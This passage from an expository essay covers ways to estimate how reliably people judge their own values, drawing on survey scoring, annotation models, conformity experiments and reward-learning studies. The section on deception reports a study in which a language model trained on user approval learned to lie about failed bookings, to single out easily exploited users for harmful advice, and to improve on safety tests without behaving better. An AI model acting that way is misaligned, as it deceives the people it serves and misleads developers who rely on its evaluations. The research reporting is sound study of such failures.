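Another approach is to make honesty pay, even though nobody can check the answers. Drazen Prelec proposed a way to do this in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004). Each person in a survey gives her own answer and also predicts how everyone else will answer. Her answer then scores

ln(actual share of people who gave it ÷ share that people predicted)

so it earns points if it turns out to be more common than people expected. She earns further points for predicting accurately.

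The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Suppose a large survey asks the residents of a town whether they want to give their savings away. The residents know the town is equally likely to be a generous one, where 40 per cent want to, or a cautious one, where 10 per cent do. A resident who wants to give updates on her own wish by Bayes' rule, so she puts the probability that the town is generous at 80 per cent and predicts that 34 per cent will say "give". A resident who wants to keep his savings puts the probability that the town is generous at 40 per cent and predicts that 22 per cent will say "give".

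If the town is generous, these predictions average about 26.2 per cent. (Prelec uses the geometric mean, which multiplies the predictions together and takes a root.) The actual share is 40 per cent, so "give" scores ln(40/26.2), or 0.42. If the town is cautious, the predictions average 23.0 per cent and the actual share is 10 per cent, so "give" scores −0.83. A resident's expected score is the average of these scores, weighted by how likely he or she thinks each kind of town is.

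| What the resident wants | Expected score for saying "give" | Expected score for saying "keep" |
|---|---|---|
| To give | 0.17 | −0.12 |
| To keep | −0.33 | 0.02 |

Both kinds of resident expect to do better by telling the truth. This holds only if the others also answer honestly and everyone started with the same beliefs about the town.

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* reports tests in which people said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items did not exist, so the researchers could catch people who claimed to know them. The scoring penalised these claims heavily, and people whose pay depended on their scores answered more truthfully. But these questions were checkable, and anyone who uses the method on values must assume it works there too.

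The scores would do little to prevent lying about the restaurant's rota, because a waiter who wants his Saturdays free may accept losing a few points to get them. The method also rewards sincerity rather than good judgement, so a drunk person maximises her expected score by reporting what she wants while drunk.

A later method by Prelec and colleagues uses the same two questions to look for the correct answer, choosing the option that is more popular than people predicted. When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people say yes and expect others to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no but expect many others to say yes, so "no" turns out more popular than predicted. MIT News reports that, across questions on state capitals, general knowledge, skin diagnoses and art prices, the method made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than a simple majority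 vote.

*Surprising Popularity*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, notes that one could use this method on questions such as the morality of abortion, because whoever runs it never needs to learn the truth. But the method works on state capitals because the people who know the answer also know what the common mistake is. People on each side of the abortion debate may predict the other side's answers equally well, and then a surprisingly popular answer would not show that those who gave it had thought more carefully.

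### When someone deceives the person

A person who falls for a deception may be sober, rested and sincere. Suppose a man at the next table says he is collecting for a children's hospital and shows the woman forged papers, and she tells her friend she wants to give him her savings. If she knew about the forgery, she would keep her money, so her answer is a mistake. An error model fitted to sober people would still treat it as strong evidence of what she wants.

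The model fails here because its error rates are averages over ordinary questions, whereas a deceiver can choose questions that people get wrong. As before, suppose that the sober woman accepts 90 per cent of correct bills and 10 per cent of wrong ones, which gives her approval a likelihood ratio of 9. Suppose also that one wrong bill in ten charges for service twice, and that she always misses this mistake but catches all others. A dishonest waiter who has noticed this will charge for service twice whenever he cheats, and she will approve every one of those bills. The likelihood ratio of her approval is then 0.9/1, so her approval is very slight evidence that his bill is wrong. Any limit that researchers had established on her average error over ordinary bills would still be true, but it wouldn't apply to her error on his bills.

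Adding "someone is trying to deceive her" to the list of conditions doesn't solve this. Researchers could hire a con artist and measure how often people fall for him, but the result would apply to his tricks, and another con artist would use different ones. Deceivers also adapt. If the woman's friend starts checking for double service charges, the waiter can find something else that she misses.

We also can't expect people to recognise the questions that will mislead them. The psychologist Koriat (2017) studied "deceptive" items, which most people get wrong. In one experiment he warned participants that some of the items were deceptive, and in another that exactly half were, but they still could not pick them out. He argues that this is because the wrong answers come from the same mental process that usually produces right ones. People could identify deceptive general-knowledge questions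 only when he told them the correct answers. Group discussion may not help, since it increases both the errors on such items and people's confidence in them. If these findings carry over to values, the woman's certainty that the collector is genuine should not reassure her friend much.

### Deception without a deceiver

A system can learn to deceive people without anyone intending it to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model to win approval from its users, as a company might do with thumbs-up ratings. Other language models played the users, who asked for personal advice, help with bookings or views on politics. The researchers did not tell the system to deceive anyone, but it learned to do so reliably. For example, it told users that a booking had gone through when the booking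 tool had failed, because users who believed this were pleased.

In one set of experiments, only 2 per cent of the simulated users would reward harmful replies. The system learned to identify those users from small differences in context and behaved well with everyone else. For example, it would encourage one user to smoke and advise another to quit. A researcher who sampled users at random would conclude that their approval was 98 per cent reliable. That figure is right as an average, but nearly all the approval of harmful replies came from the other 2 per cent.

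Williams and colleagues argue that their simulated users' feedback is plausible for a minority of real users, and that a small minority is enough to produce the harmful behaviour. As a remedy, they tried mixing in ordinary safety training, which barely reduced that behaviour but improved the system's scores on safety tests, and so could give developers false confidence. Having another language model filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led the system to manipulate people more subtly.

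### Persuasion

Checking what a person has been told is a better defence against deception than estimating how often she makes mistakes. The woman's friend can telephone the hospital. If the collector is a fraud, the friend can tell the woman and ask her again, without estimating how gullible she is. This works when her answer depends on one or two claims that a friend has time to check.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 written conversations. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a person for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated. AI raised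 it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. After the debaters had trained against the AI, it still led by about 4 points.

The gap closed when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and as briefly as the debaters, which also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very closely, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

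Persuasion is not always deception, and some people in these conversations probably came closer to their considered answers because they learned something. If learning were the main effect, we would expect true claims to persuade better than false ones. The evidence that they don't is suggestive at best, because the researchers did not assign true and false claims at random. Still, it indicates that a person who has just talked to a persuasive AI can feel well informed without being so. An error model that counts "informed" as a good condition would then overestimate how reliable her judgment is.

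When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A listener who suspects that someone has talked the woman into giving away her savings should therefore ask her again in several months.

Waiting helps only if she hasn't acted yet. In the last experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children straight after the conversation. Those who had talked to an AI gave about 15 pence more on average than those who had talked to professional fundraisers. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate, but the charity had already received the first donations.

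## Fitting the model to data

A researcher fitting an error model for sincere people can count their errors on checkable questions. Nobody can check their answers about values, so the researcher has to infer from those answers how errors about values differ.

### Collecting the answers

In an invented example, a researcher recruits 300 people. Each person answers 40 checkable yes/no questions and 20 value questions in each of four conditions: rested and sober, after several drinks, under time pressure, and with leading wording. The researcher varies the order from person to person so that practice does not look like an effect of drink.

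The checkable questions should range from easy to hard, because people may be less reliable about their values than about bills. People should also earn something for each correct answer, so the researcher knows what they are trying to do. The podcast host Daniel Filan, interviewing Rohin Shah about his work on learning human biases, suggested paying in lottery tickets. A second 100 pounds may matter less to someone than the first, but two lottery tickets are worth exactly twice as much as one to anyone who wants the prize and weighs outcomes by their probability.

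People need to answer each value question more than once. If the woman in the restaurant says "keep" when sober and "give" when drunk, the drink may have changed her answer, or she may be so unsure that she would have answered differently on two sober days. Asking her twice while sober shows how much her answers vary without the drink. The researcher should leave several weeks between the two sober answers and mix the question with others, because otherwise the woman may repeat what she remembers saying.

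### The likelihood

The likelihood is the probability that a model with particular error rates would produce the answers the researcher collected. The simplest way to fit the model is to find the error rates that maximize this probability.

For yes/no questions with errors equally likely in both directions, it is convenient to work with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of a right answer. An accuracy of 90 per cent means odds of 9 to 1 and log-odds of about 2.2, while 50 per cent means log-odds of 0. A simple model for checkable questions is

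log-odds of a right answer = α + κ − d

where α is the person's skill, κ is the effect of the condition (0 when sober) and d is the difficulty of the question. On a value question, the answer is right if it matches the considered answer, and the value-specific difference m adds a term:

log-odds of matching the considered answer = α + κ − d + ln m

These formulas give the probability of each answer, and the likelihood multiplies the probabilities together:

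L = ∏ e(a | t, c) × ∏ [ Σ π(v) ∏ P(a | v, c) ]

The first product runs over all the checkable answers, and the second runs over every pairing of a person with a value question. The considered answer v is unknown, so the sum runs over its possible values and weights each by π(v), the share of people who have that considered answer. The product inside the brackets runs over the person's repeated answers to the question.

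For example, suppose the woman says "keep" on two sober occasions and "give" once when drunk, and the model sets her accuracy at 90 per cent sober and 60 per cent drunk. If her considered answer is "keep", the probability of her three answers is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.324. If it is "give", the probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.006. If half of people hold each considered answer, she contributes the average, 0.165, to the likelihood. Lowering the drunk accuracy to 40 per cent would raise her contribution to 0.245, so her answers alone favour a model in which drunk people are usually wrong about their values. People who give the same answer drunk and sober raise the estimate of drunk accuracy.

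For leading questions, the model needs separate error rates for questions whose right answer is yes and those whose right answer is no.

The researcher cannot use these answers to separate the difficulty of value questions from a value-specific difference that is the same in every condition, because the model would make the same predictions if all the value questions were harder and m were larger to match. The researcher can resolve this by setting m to 1 for sober answers. In the other conditions, m then measures whether answers about values worsen less or more than answers about bills.

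The researcher also has to limit m, because a model with an unlimited m can fit any answers. Shah mentions a similar problem in his conversation with Filan. A planner that works one way in one environment and a different way in another is technically still a single planner, so assuming that people use the same planner everywhere rules out little unless the planner is also simple. The researcher can impose simplicity here by expecting m to be close to 1 and moving away from that only when many answers require it.

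### When each person gives few answers

Suppose that people in the study average 60 per cent accuracy on checkable questions when drunk, and that one man gets 9 out of 10 right. The researcher would estimate the man's drunk accuracy at 60 per cent if she treated everyone alike, or at 90 per cent if she used only the man's own answers. His high score could easily be luck, since about 14 in 300 people with a true accuracy of 60 per cent would get at least 9 out of 10.

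Partial pooling gives an estimate between the two. The researcher treats each person's accuracy as a draw from a population and estimates the population's average and spread together with the model's other parameters. If the population counts for as much as 20 answers, 12 of them right, the estimate of the man's accuracy is (12 + 9)/(20 + 10), or 70 per cent. If he had got 90 out of 100 right, it would be 85 per cent. The figure of 20 also comes from the data, and it is larger when people respond to drink in similar ways.

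Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (2018), tested this approach on people who label text for language research. In one of their datasets, 294 people labelled phrases as part of a game, and at least a quarter of them labelled four phrases or fewer, which is too few to estimate a separate error rate for each person. Across four datasets, models that allowed for differences between people generally did better than models that did not, but when a model estimated each person separately, its estimates of skill could reflect luck.

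### Error rates without an answer key

In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate people's error rates when no correct answers are available. They applied their method to medical records, where observers may record different things about the same patient and the true response is unknown. The method is now widely used to combine labels from many annotators of machine learning data.

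Suppose that three friends, Ann, Ben and Cal, each look over the same 100 bills and say whether the totals are right. The method starts by taking the majority verdict on each bill as the truth. Measured against those verdicts, Ann is wrong 5 per cent of the time, Ben 10 per cent and Cal 40 per cent. The method then uses these error rates to reconsider each bill. Suppose Ann says that a total is right, while Ben and Cal say that it is wrong. If right and wrong totals are equally common, the odds that the total is right are

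(0.95/0.05) × (0.10/0.90) × (0.40/0.60) ≈ 1.4

which is a probability of about 58 per cent. Ann's one vote outweighs the other two. The method then recalculates everyone's error rates using the new probabilities, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. The documentation of the crowdsourcing company Toloka describes the same two steps, with a full table of error probabilities for each worker. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure".

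A researcher can use the same method on value questions by treating each condition as an annotator. The woman's answers when sober, drunk and hurried take the place of Ann's, Ben's and Cal's answers, and her considered answer takes the place of the true total.

This comparison has two weaknesses. First, annotators' errors may not be independent, since a hard item misleads several of them at once. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) adds measures of how difficult each item is, how well it separates good annotators from bad ones, and how easy it is to guess. Second, the result is what the same paper calls a consensus category, and the consensus may be wrong. If sober, drunk and hurried people all give an answer that they would abandon after learning more, the method will return that answer with high confidence.

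Companies that pay annotators often mix in items whose answers they already know, and Paun and colleagues note that models of this kind can include such items. The checkable questions serve the same purpose here, but they differ more from the questions around them than known items in a labelling task usually differ from the other items, so the researcher still needs m.

### What repetition shows

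Suppose that a person's answers to yes/no value questions match her considered answers with probability p, independently each time, and that her considered answers stay fixed. Two answers to the same question agree if both match the considered answer or if both miss it:

probability of agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If sober people give the same answer twice 68 per cent of the time, the probability p that an answer is right could be 0.8, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. It could also be 0.2, which gives the same sum. Asking more often doesn't help, since a person who is right 80 per cent of the time gives the same pattern of answers as a person with the opposite considered answers who is right 20 per cent of the time. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's anti-rational planner again. To choose 0.8, the researcher has to assume that sober people are right about their own values more often than not.

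The estimate is also imprecise. With 100 pairs of answers, the margin of error on 68 per cent agreement is about 9 points either way, so p could be anywhere from about 0.71 to 0.87. Low accuracy is even harder to measure. If drunk people are right 60 per cent of the time, they agree with themselves 52 per cent of the time, 2 points more than people who answer at random. Comparing each drunk answer with a sober one works better. If sober people are right 80 per cent of the time, the two answers agree 56 per cent of the time, 6 points above chance.

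Errors that recur make people look more accurate than they are. Suppose the woman matches her considered answer 90 per cent of the time on four-fifths of value questions, but only 10 per cent of the time on the rest, perhaps because she has the same false belief every time. Her overall accuracy is 74 per cent, but she agrees with herself 82 per cent of the time on both kinds of question, so the formula gives 90 per cent. Memory has a similar effect. If a person with an accuracy of 80 per cent repeats her earlier answer half the time, agreement rises from 68 to 84 per cent, and the formula gives 91 per cent.

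Adding a difficulty parameter for each question does not solve this, because a question the woman reliably gets wrong produces the same answers as an easy question with the opposite considered answer. Checkable questions can at least show how often errors recur. Suppose she gets 10 per cent of bills wrong, and sees the ones she got wrong again a month later. If her errors are independent, she should get about 10 per cent of them wrong again. If she gets 60 per cent wrong, most of her errors are systematic, and the researcher has reason to suspect that agreement overstates her accuracy about values too.

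### How accuracy falls

Suppose drink lowers accuracy on checkable questions from 90 to 60 per cent, and a researcher has used repetition to estimate sober accuracy on value questions at 80 per cent. Even if errors carry over exactly, the estimate of drunk accuracy on value questions depends on which quantity the researcher transfers from the checkable questions.

In the log-odds model above, drink subtracts a fixed amount from the log-odds, which is the same as dividing the odds by a fixed number. If accuracy falls from 90 to 60 per cent, the odds fall from 9 to 1.5, so that number is 6. An accuracy of 80 per cent means odds of 4, which drink would reduce to 0.67, an accuracy of 40 per cent. Alternatively, drink could multiply the log-odds by a fixed factor. The fall from 90 to 60 per cent takes the log-odds from 2.20 to 0.41, so the factor is about 0.18. At 80 per cent the log-odds are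 1.39, which drink would reduce to 0.26, an accuracy of 56 per cent.

| Effect of drink | Drunk accuracy on value questions | Likelihood ratio of a drunk "give" |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracts a fixed amount from the log-odds | 40% | 0.67 |
| Subtracts 30 percentage points | 50% | 1 |
| Multiplies the log-odds by a fixed factor | 56% | 1.3 |
| Makes people guess on three questions in four | 57.5% | 1.35 |

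All four rules fit the checkable figures perfectly, but they differ on whether the woman saying "give" when drunk is weak evidence that she wants to give her savings away or weak evidence that she doesn't.

Psychology gives some reason to prefer the last two rules when drink mainly adds random error, because random error moves accuracy towards 50 per cent but not past it. The subtraction rule implies that people who were guessing when sober would be right only 14 per cent of the time when drunk, which makes sense only if something pushes them towards wrong answers, as a leading question can.

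Checkable questions of the right difficulty can show which rule fits checkable answers. If the researcher includes bills that sober people judge correctly 80 per cent of the time, 200 drunk answers would easily distinguish an accuracy of 40 per cent from one of 56. Distinguishing 56 from 57.5 would take thousands of answers, but the difference hardly affects how much to trust the woman. If the checkable questions match the value questions in sober accuracy, the researcher can measure drunk accuracy on them directly, without choosing a rule.

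The wrong rule can also create a value-specific difference where none exists. Suppose drink multiplies the log-odds by the same factor for both kinds of question, but the researcher's model subtracts from them instead. The model predicts a drunk accuracy of 40 per cent on value questions, but the answers indicate 56 per cent, so the fit sets m to about 1.9 to close the gap. The researcher would then report that drink impairs value judgements less than it impairs arithmetic.

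*Bias or Optimality?* (2025) gives an example of this problem from research on how people learn from partly random feedback. Psychologists often fit a model with constant learning rates to people's choices and find that people learn more from good news than from bad, and more from results that support their choices. In the paper, fitting this model to a simulated agent that learned by Bayes' rule without any bias produced the same two biases. The agent's learning rate fell as it gained experience, and a model with constant rates could represent this only as bias.

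### Holding out conditions

The usual way to test a fitted model is to set some of the data aside and see how well the model predicts it. Paun and colleagues divided each annotator's labels into five parts, fitted their models to four, and measured how much probability the models gave to the labels in the fifth. This test requires no answer key, so it also works for value questions.

The researcher should test the model by holding out all the value answers from some conditions, because an AI will meet people in conditions that nobody has studied. For drunkenness, this means giving the model everyone's checkable answers when drunk but none of their value answers. The model has to predict the value answers from the checkable ones and from what it has learned about m in other conditions. Holding out answers at random would be too easy a test, because the model would already have been fitted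 to other value answers from the same condition.

Nobody knows the considered answers, so the researcher tests predictions about how often people's drunk and sober answers match. If drunk accuracy on value questions is 40 per cent, the answers will match 44 per cent of the time. If it is 56 per cent, they will match 54 per cent of the time. If the answers match for 54 out of 100 people, the results are about 7 times as probable under the model that predicted 54 per cent as under the other. With 500 people and the same proportion, they are more than 20,000 times as probable.

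Good predictions of this kind would not identify the considered answers, because reversing them all leaves every rate of agreement unchanged.

### Models fitted to games and mazes

The closest existing implementations use navigation tasks and video games, where researchers can set a person's goal. Reddy, Dragan and Levine, in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), assume that people act sensibly given what they believe, but have false beliefs about how their actions affect the world. Their algorithm finds the beliefs that make a person's actions most probable on tasks with known goals. It then keeps those beliefs fixed while inferring what the person wants on new tasks.

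Fitting the model takes several known tasks with different goals. If the only task is to reach a flag, an algorithm can explain any move by supposing that the player believes every move leads to the flag. Several tasks rule this out because a single set of beliefs has to explain the player's moves in all of them. This is also a reason to use many kinds of checkable question.

In simulations, the algorithm recovered the goals of agents with false beliefs, while a standard method that assumed their beliefs were true did not. Learning goals and beliefs at the same time worked better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. A researcher fitting an error model could similarly estimate the effects of each condition from checkable answers first, then hold them fixed while estimating m.

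Reddy and colleagues then had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players often crashed, as if they underestimated gravity, and the algorithm inferred that they were playing as though the game ran more slowly than it did. A program used this inference to work out where each player was trying to go next, and chose the thrusters that would take the craft there. With its help, players landed successfully much more often. Their agreement that the craft carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7.

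Better landings are only indirect evidence that the algorithm found the players' real beliefs, which nobody could observe. A program that slowed the craft for some other reason might also have improved landings. The study with people also inferred only where a player wanted to go next. Inferring whole reward functions was tested only in simulation.

Different kinds of error can be hard to tell apart even when the right action is known. In *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors*, Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues (2021) tried to separate blind spots, meaning things a person or machine cannot perceive, from random slips. They simulated an agent that collected green objects and avoided red ones but could not tell the colours apart, and made it act at random 10 per cent of the time. From 100 observations, their model gave the correct blind spot a probability of 70 per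 cent, but its most likely value for the rate of random action was 40 per cent, the highest available. A model that allowed for almost no random slips did worse, attributing them to additional blind spots when the agent acted at random 30 per cent of the time. An error model for drunk people should therefore include both random and systematic errors, even if the data give little information about the exact proportions.

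The simulations by Shah and colleagues also began with known goals, and their full results help to explain the mixed findings described earlier. When agents made no random errors, an exact planner that assumed no bias recovered 96.1 per cent of the available reward from naive agents that gave in to temptation, while the neural network that had learned their bias recovered 91.1 per cent. Averaged over all the agents, including those that also made random errors, the exact planner recovered only 71.9 per cent, against 89.5 per cent for the network. In his interview with Filan, Shah calls the version with known rewards "unrealistic in practice", though this objection is weaker for paid arithmetic.

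In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) fitted a single number, the rationality coefficient β of the standard noisy-rational model. Under this model, a person choosing between two routes whose rewards differ by 1 picks the better one 50 per cent of the time if β is 0, 73 per cent if β is 1, and 95 per cent if β is 3. Researchers often simply set β to 1. Ghosal and colleagues first gave simulated people a known goal, observed their choices, and found the β that made those choices most likely. They then used this β to infer unknown goals.

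Overestimating β did much more damage than underestimating it. The same asymmetry appears with yes/no answers. If a drunk person is right 60 per cent of the time, her errors are independent, and she says "give" twice, a listener who began undecided should be 69 per cent confident that she means it. A listener who assumes she is right 90 per cent of the time will be almost 99 per cent confident. Underestimating her accuracy only makes the listener too hesitant.

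This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's finding that a wrong β does not change how the inferred reward ranks courses of action, because they assume that the observer knows the person's behaviour completely. Ghosal and colleagues inferred each reward from five pieces of feedback. With so little evidence, an observer who trusts every choice too much will treat a slip as a preference.

Fitting β also helped when simulated people had a systematic bias that the model did not include, such as short-sightedness. It did not help with people who were too optimistic about outcomes. For them, the best β varied with the goal, so a value fitted on one goal did not suit another. But for extremely short-sighted people, inference went wrong even though β was stable and the model fitted their behaviour closely, because under the model many different rewards explained that behaviour about equally well.

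The accompanying study had only seven participants. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five goals, and the researchers fitted β on four goals and tested it on the fifth. They deliberately made the controls for demonstrations slippery, and the fitted β did better than the default on that task. Comparisons were easy, participants made few errors, and fitting β made little difference. The researchers had told participants which goal to pursue, which they describe as assuming that one can "incept" a goal into someone's head. They leave open how to measure β without this assumption.

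*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) extends this line of work to six kinds of feedback, including ratings, corrections and descriptions, and treats each as a choice from a set of options. In a model of mistakes about values, the kind of feedback would be part of the condition, since a person might rate two plans inaccurately but still compare them correctly.

### When the fitted model is slightly wrong

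Every fitted model will contain some error, so it matters how much that error affects the inferred values. The hopeful result of Hong and colleagues has the form

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the model and the person

where c measures how sharply the person's choices respond to changes in the reward. The divergence is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If drunk people are right 60 per cent of the time and the model says 90, the divergence is about 0.31. If the model says 65, it is about 0.005. Where the bound applies, improving the estimate from 90 to 65 would therefore reduce the largest possible average error by a factor of nearly 60.

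To check this with people, Hong and colleagues collected games of Lunar Lander from 10 players and trained a program to imitate them. Like the players in the earlier study, these players failed to allow properly for gravity. The researchers then inferred the position of the landing pad using a series of models, starting with one that assumed nearly perfect play and mixing in more of the imitation each time. The inferred position became more accurate as the models became more like the players, with no sudden failures. But a person's values are much more complicated than the position of a landing pad, which is a single number.

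The proof also assumes that one reward explains the person's behaviour better than any other, so it does not cover the case where her values are the exact opposite of the inferred ones.

The bound is weakest for decisions about the distant future. Hong and colleagues apply it to people who discount the future more than the model assumes. The size of the bound depends on the discount factor, the share of a reward's value that remains after one step of delay. The bound multiplies an error in this factor by about 100 when the true and assumed factors are both close to 0.9, and by about 10,000 when both are close to 0.99. A small mistake about how much the woman cares about later years could therefore greatly change what a model infers about her savings.

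## Testing whether errors carry over from facts to values

The most direct way to test the carry-over assumption is to apply the same distortion to checkable questions and value questions, then compare how far the answers move. Group pressure suits this test because an experimenter can stage it the same way for questions about line lengths, opinions and moral dilemmas. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a reference line, after several actors posing as participants had all named the same wrong one. People agreed with the actors in about a third of their answers.

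### Group pressure

Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated Asch's experiment with 210 participants recruited on campus in Bern and added questions about politics. Each participant answered fifth in a group of six, and the other five were actors. On six of the ten line tasks the actors all gave the same wrong answer, and participants answered these wrongly 33 per cent of the time. When the actors were right, hardly anyone made a mistake. The group then answered five yes/no questions about whether various bodies should have more power or freedom. For each question, the actors all said yes in some sessions and all said no in the others.

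| Who should have more power or freedom? | Participants saying yes after the group said yes | Participants saying yes after the group said no |
|---|---|---|
| The Swiss federal government | 27% | 3% |
| Trade unions | 72% | 29% |
| The employers' association | 44% | 6% |
| Citizens | 81% | 33% |
| Companies | 46% | 8% |

The average gap between the two columns is 38 points, which Franzen and Mader consider strikingly close to the 33 per cent for lines. But the figure for lines is the share of answers that were wrong, while the figure for opinions is the difference between people pushed towards yes and people pushed towards no. Nobody answered the political questions without hearing the group's answers.

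A simple model shows when the comparison is fair. Suppose a share b of people would say yes on their own, and anyone who disagrees with the group switches to its answer with probability k. When the group says yes, the share saying yes is b + (1 − b)k. When the group says no, it is b(1 − k). The difference is k, whatever b is. On the line tasks, almost everyone would be right without the group, so the error rate is also about k. In this model, people gave in to the group 33 per cent of the time on lines and 38 per cent of the time on opinions. If people switch more readily to yes than to no, the 38 per cent is an average of two rates, which this experiment can't separate.

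These figures give a rough estimate of the value-specific difference, m, if we treat the answer a person would have given without the group as her considered answer. Under pressure, people kept to the right answer on lines 67 per cent of the time (odds of about 2) and to their own opinion 62 per cent of the time (odds of about 1.6). The ratio of these odds gives an m of about 0.8, which is close to 1, the value m would have if errors carried over exactly.

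The estimate changes if participants earn money for correct answers. Franzen and Mader paid about half of their participants one franc for each line they judged correctly, and this group's error rate was 25 per cent. The odds of a right answer are therefore 3 to 1, and m falls to about 0.54. Payment gives people a reason to resist the group, which they don't have when asked for their opinion, so an error model fitted only to paid answers would underestimate how far a group sways opinions.

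The match also depends on which lines the researchers chose. Without payment, the error rate was 10 per cent on one task and 47 per cent on another, so a different selection could have made the results for lines much more or much less like those for opinions. The political questions always came after the lines. By then participants had heard the actors make several obvious mistakes, which may have weakened the group's influence. Participants who had already given in several times may instead have found it easier to do so again.

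Kundu and Cummins (2013), in *Morality and Conformity*, applied Asch's method to moral dilemmas. Compared with people who answered alone, those who heard actors condemn a generally permitted act judged it less permissible, and those who heard actors approve of a generally forbidden act judged it more permissible. The experiment had only 33 participants, according to *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity*. It shows that groups influence moral judgements, but it included no checkable task, so it can't show whether groups influence moral judgements as much as they influence answers to checkable questions.

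Kim, Chen and colleagues (2016) made that comparison with children. They asked 132 preschoolers to compare the lengths of lines, and to say how acceptable it was to break moral rules and social conventions. The children answered alone, and again after watching two other children give consistently wrong or immoral answers. They conformed on all three tasks, but more on conventions than on morals or lines. The results suggest that errors on factual questions may carry over to moral questions but not to questions of custom, though adults may respond differently from young children.

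Other experiments suggest that the size of the effect depends on the kind of value question. *Conformorality* (Lisciandra, Colombo and Nilsenova, 2012) found that people conform even on moral norms, especially when other people are strongly present, though less than on norms of decency or social convention. *An Asymmetric Moral Conformity Effect* (2016) found that people conformed to majorities who judged by moral rules but not to majorities who judged by consequences. Questions about lines and bills have no counterpart to this asymmetry, so measurements on checkable questions could not have predicted it. A modeller would need different values of m for a group that says "you must never break a promise" and a group that says "break it if more people benefit".

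Conformity also varies from one moral dilemma to another. In *Online Moral Conformity*, Paruzel-Czachura, Wojciechowska and Bostyn (2023) had 120 adults judge dilemmas over Zoom, either alone or after four actors who gave the opposite of the usual answer. They expected more conformity than Asch had found, because moral dilemmas are harder and more subjective than judging the length of lines. The actors swayed participants overall, but had an effect on only four of the eight dilemmas that tested for conformity.

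A conforming answer can also be insincere. Most of Asch's participants said afterwards either that they had concluded they must be misjudging the lines, or that they had known the right answer but did not want to stand out. The second group were closer to lying than to making a mistake. Asking people again in private would help to identify them, because someone who doubts her own judgement may give the same answer when alone.

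An average rate of conformity also doesn't show how much people differ. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how psychologists present such findings, points out that about 68 per cent of the answers in Asch's critical trials were independent and that some participants never conformed. A friend who knows that the woman has resisted the group on several wrong bills therefore has some reason to trust her answer about her savings more than the average suggests. This is a good reason only if the people who resist the group on facts are also the ones who resist it on values. Checking that is a stricter test of carry-over than comparing two averages.

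### Weighting people by their record

Risk analysts already weight people's judgements by how well they did on questions with known answers. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known method, which he set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). To estimate how likely a dam is to fail, for example, an analyst asks several engineers and also gives them about ten "seed" questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn.

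For each question, an expert gives three numbers that she thinks have, respectively, a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance of being too high. If she judges her uncertainty well, about nine in ten true answers will fall between her lowest and highest numbers. If only four in ten do, she is overconfident, since an expert with accurate ranges would do that badly only about once in 7,000 sets of ten questions. Cooke's test also counts how many answers fall on each side of the middle number. An expert's weight is her score on this test multiplied by a measure of how narrow her ranges are, and an expert who scores below a threshold gets no weight.

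In *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017), Abigail Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies that had used the method. For each study, they set the weights using 80 per cent of the seed questions and tested the combined judgement on the rest. Weighting experts by performance beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies because it produced much narrower ranges. Equal weighting did somewhat better on accuracy alone, meaning how often the true answers fell where the ranges implied they should.

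Robert Clemen had been more sceptical in *Comment on Cooke's Classical Method* (2008). He left out one seed question at a time, predicted it from the others, and found no clear advantage for performance weighting in 14 studies. Cooke objected that this test is unfair to his method. Leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises her weight, and the test then uses that higher weight to predict that question.

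Even the favourable results show only that a record on some factual questions helps to predict performance on other factual questions from the same field, which is just part of what an error model needs. They rarely cover the questions that the analyst cared about, because the answers to those seldom become known. Questions about values differ even more from the questions tested, and rewarding narrow ranges makes little sense for them, because a person who is very sure how much she would mind losing her savings may simply have thought about it less.

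Cooke's method also gives weight to people, whereas an error model discounts judgments made under particular conditions. Suppose a village is choosing between a playground and a car park. Residents with a good record of estimating traffic should have more influence on the traffic forecast, but that record gives no reason to let them decide how much children's play matters. Expertise in moral reasoning is not an obvious basis for weights either, because professional philosophers' verdicts depend on the order of the questions about as much as other people's do. Comparing a person's judgments across conditions avoids this problem because it does not give one person's values more weight than another's.

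### Measuring error without an answer key

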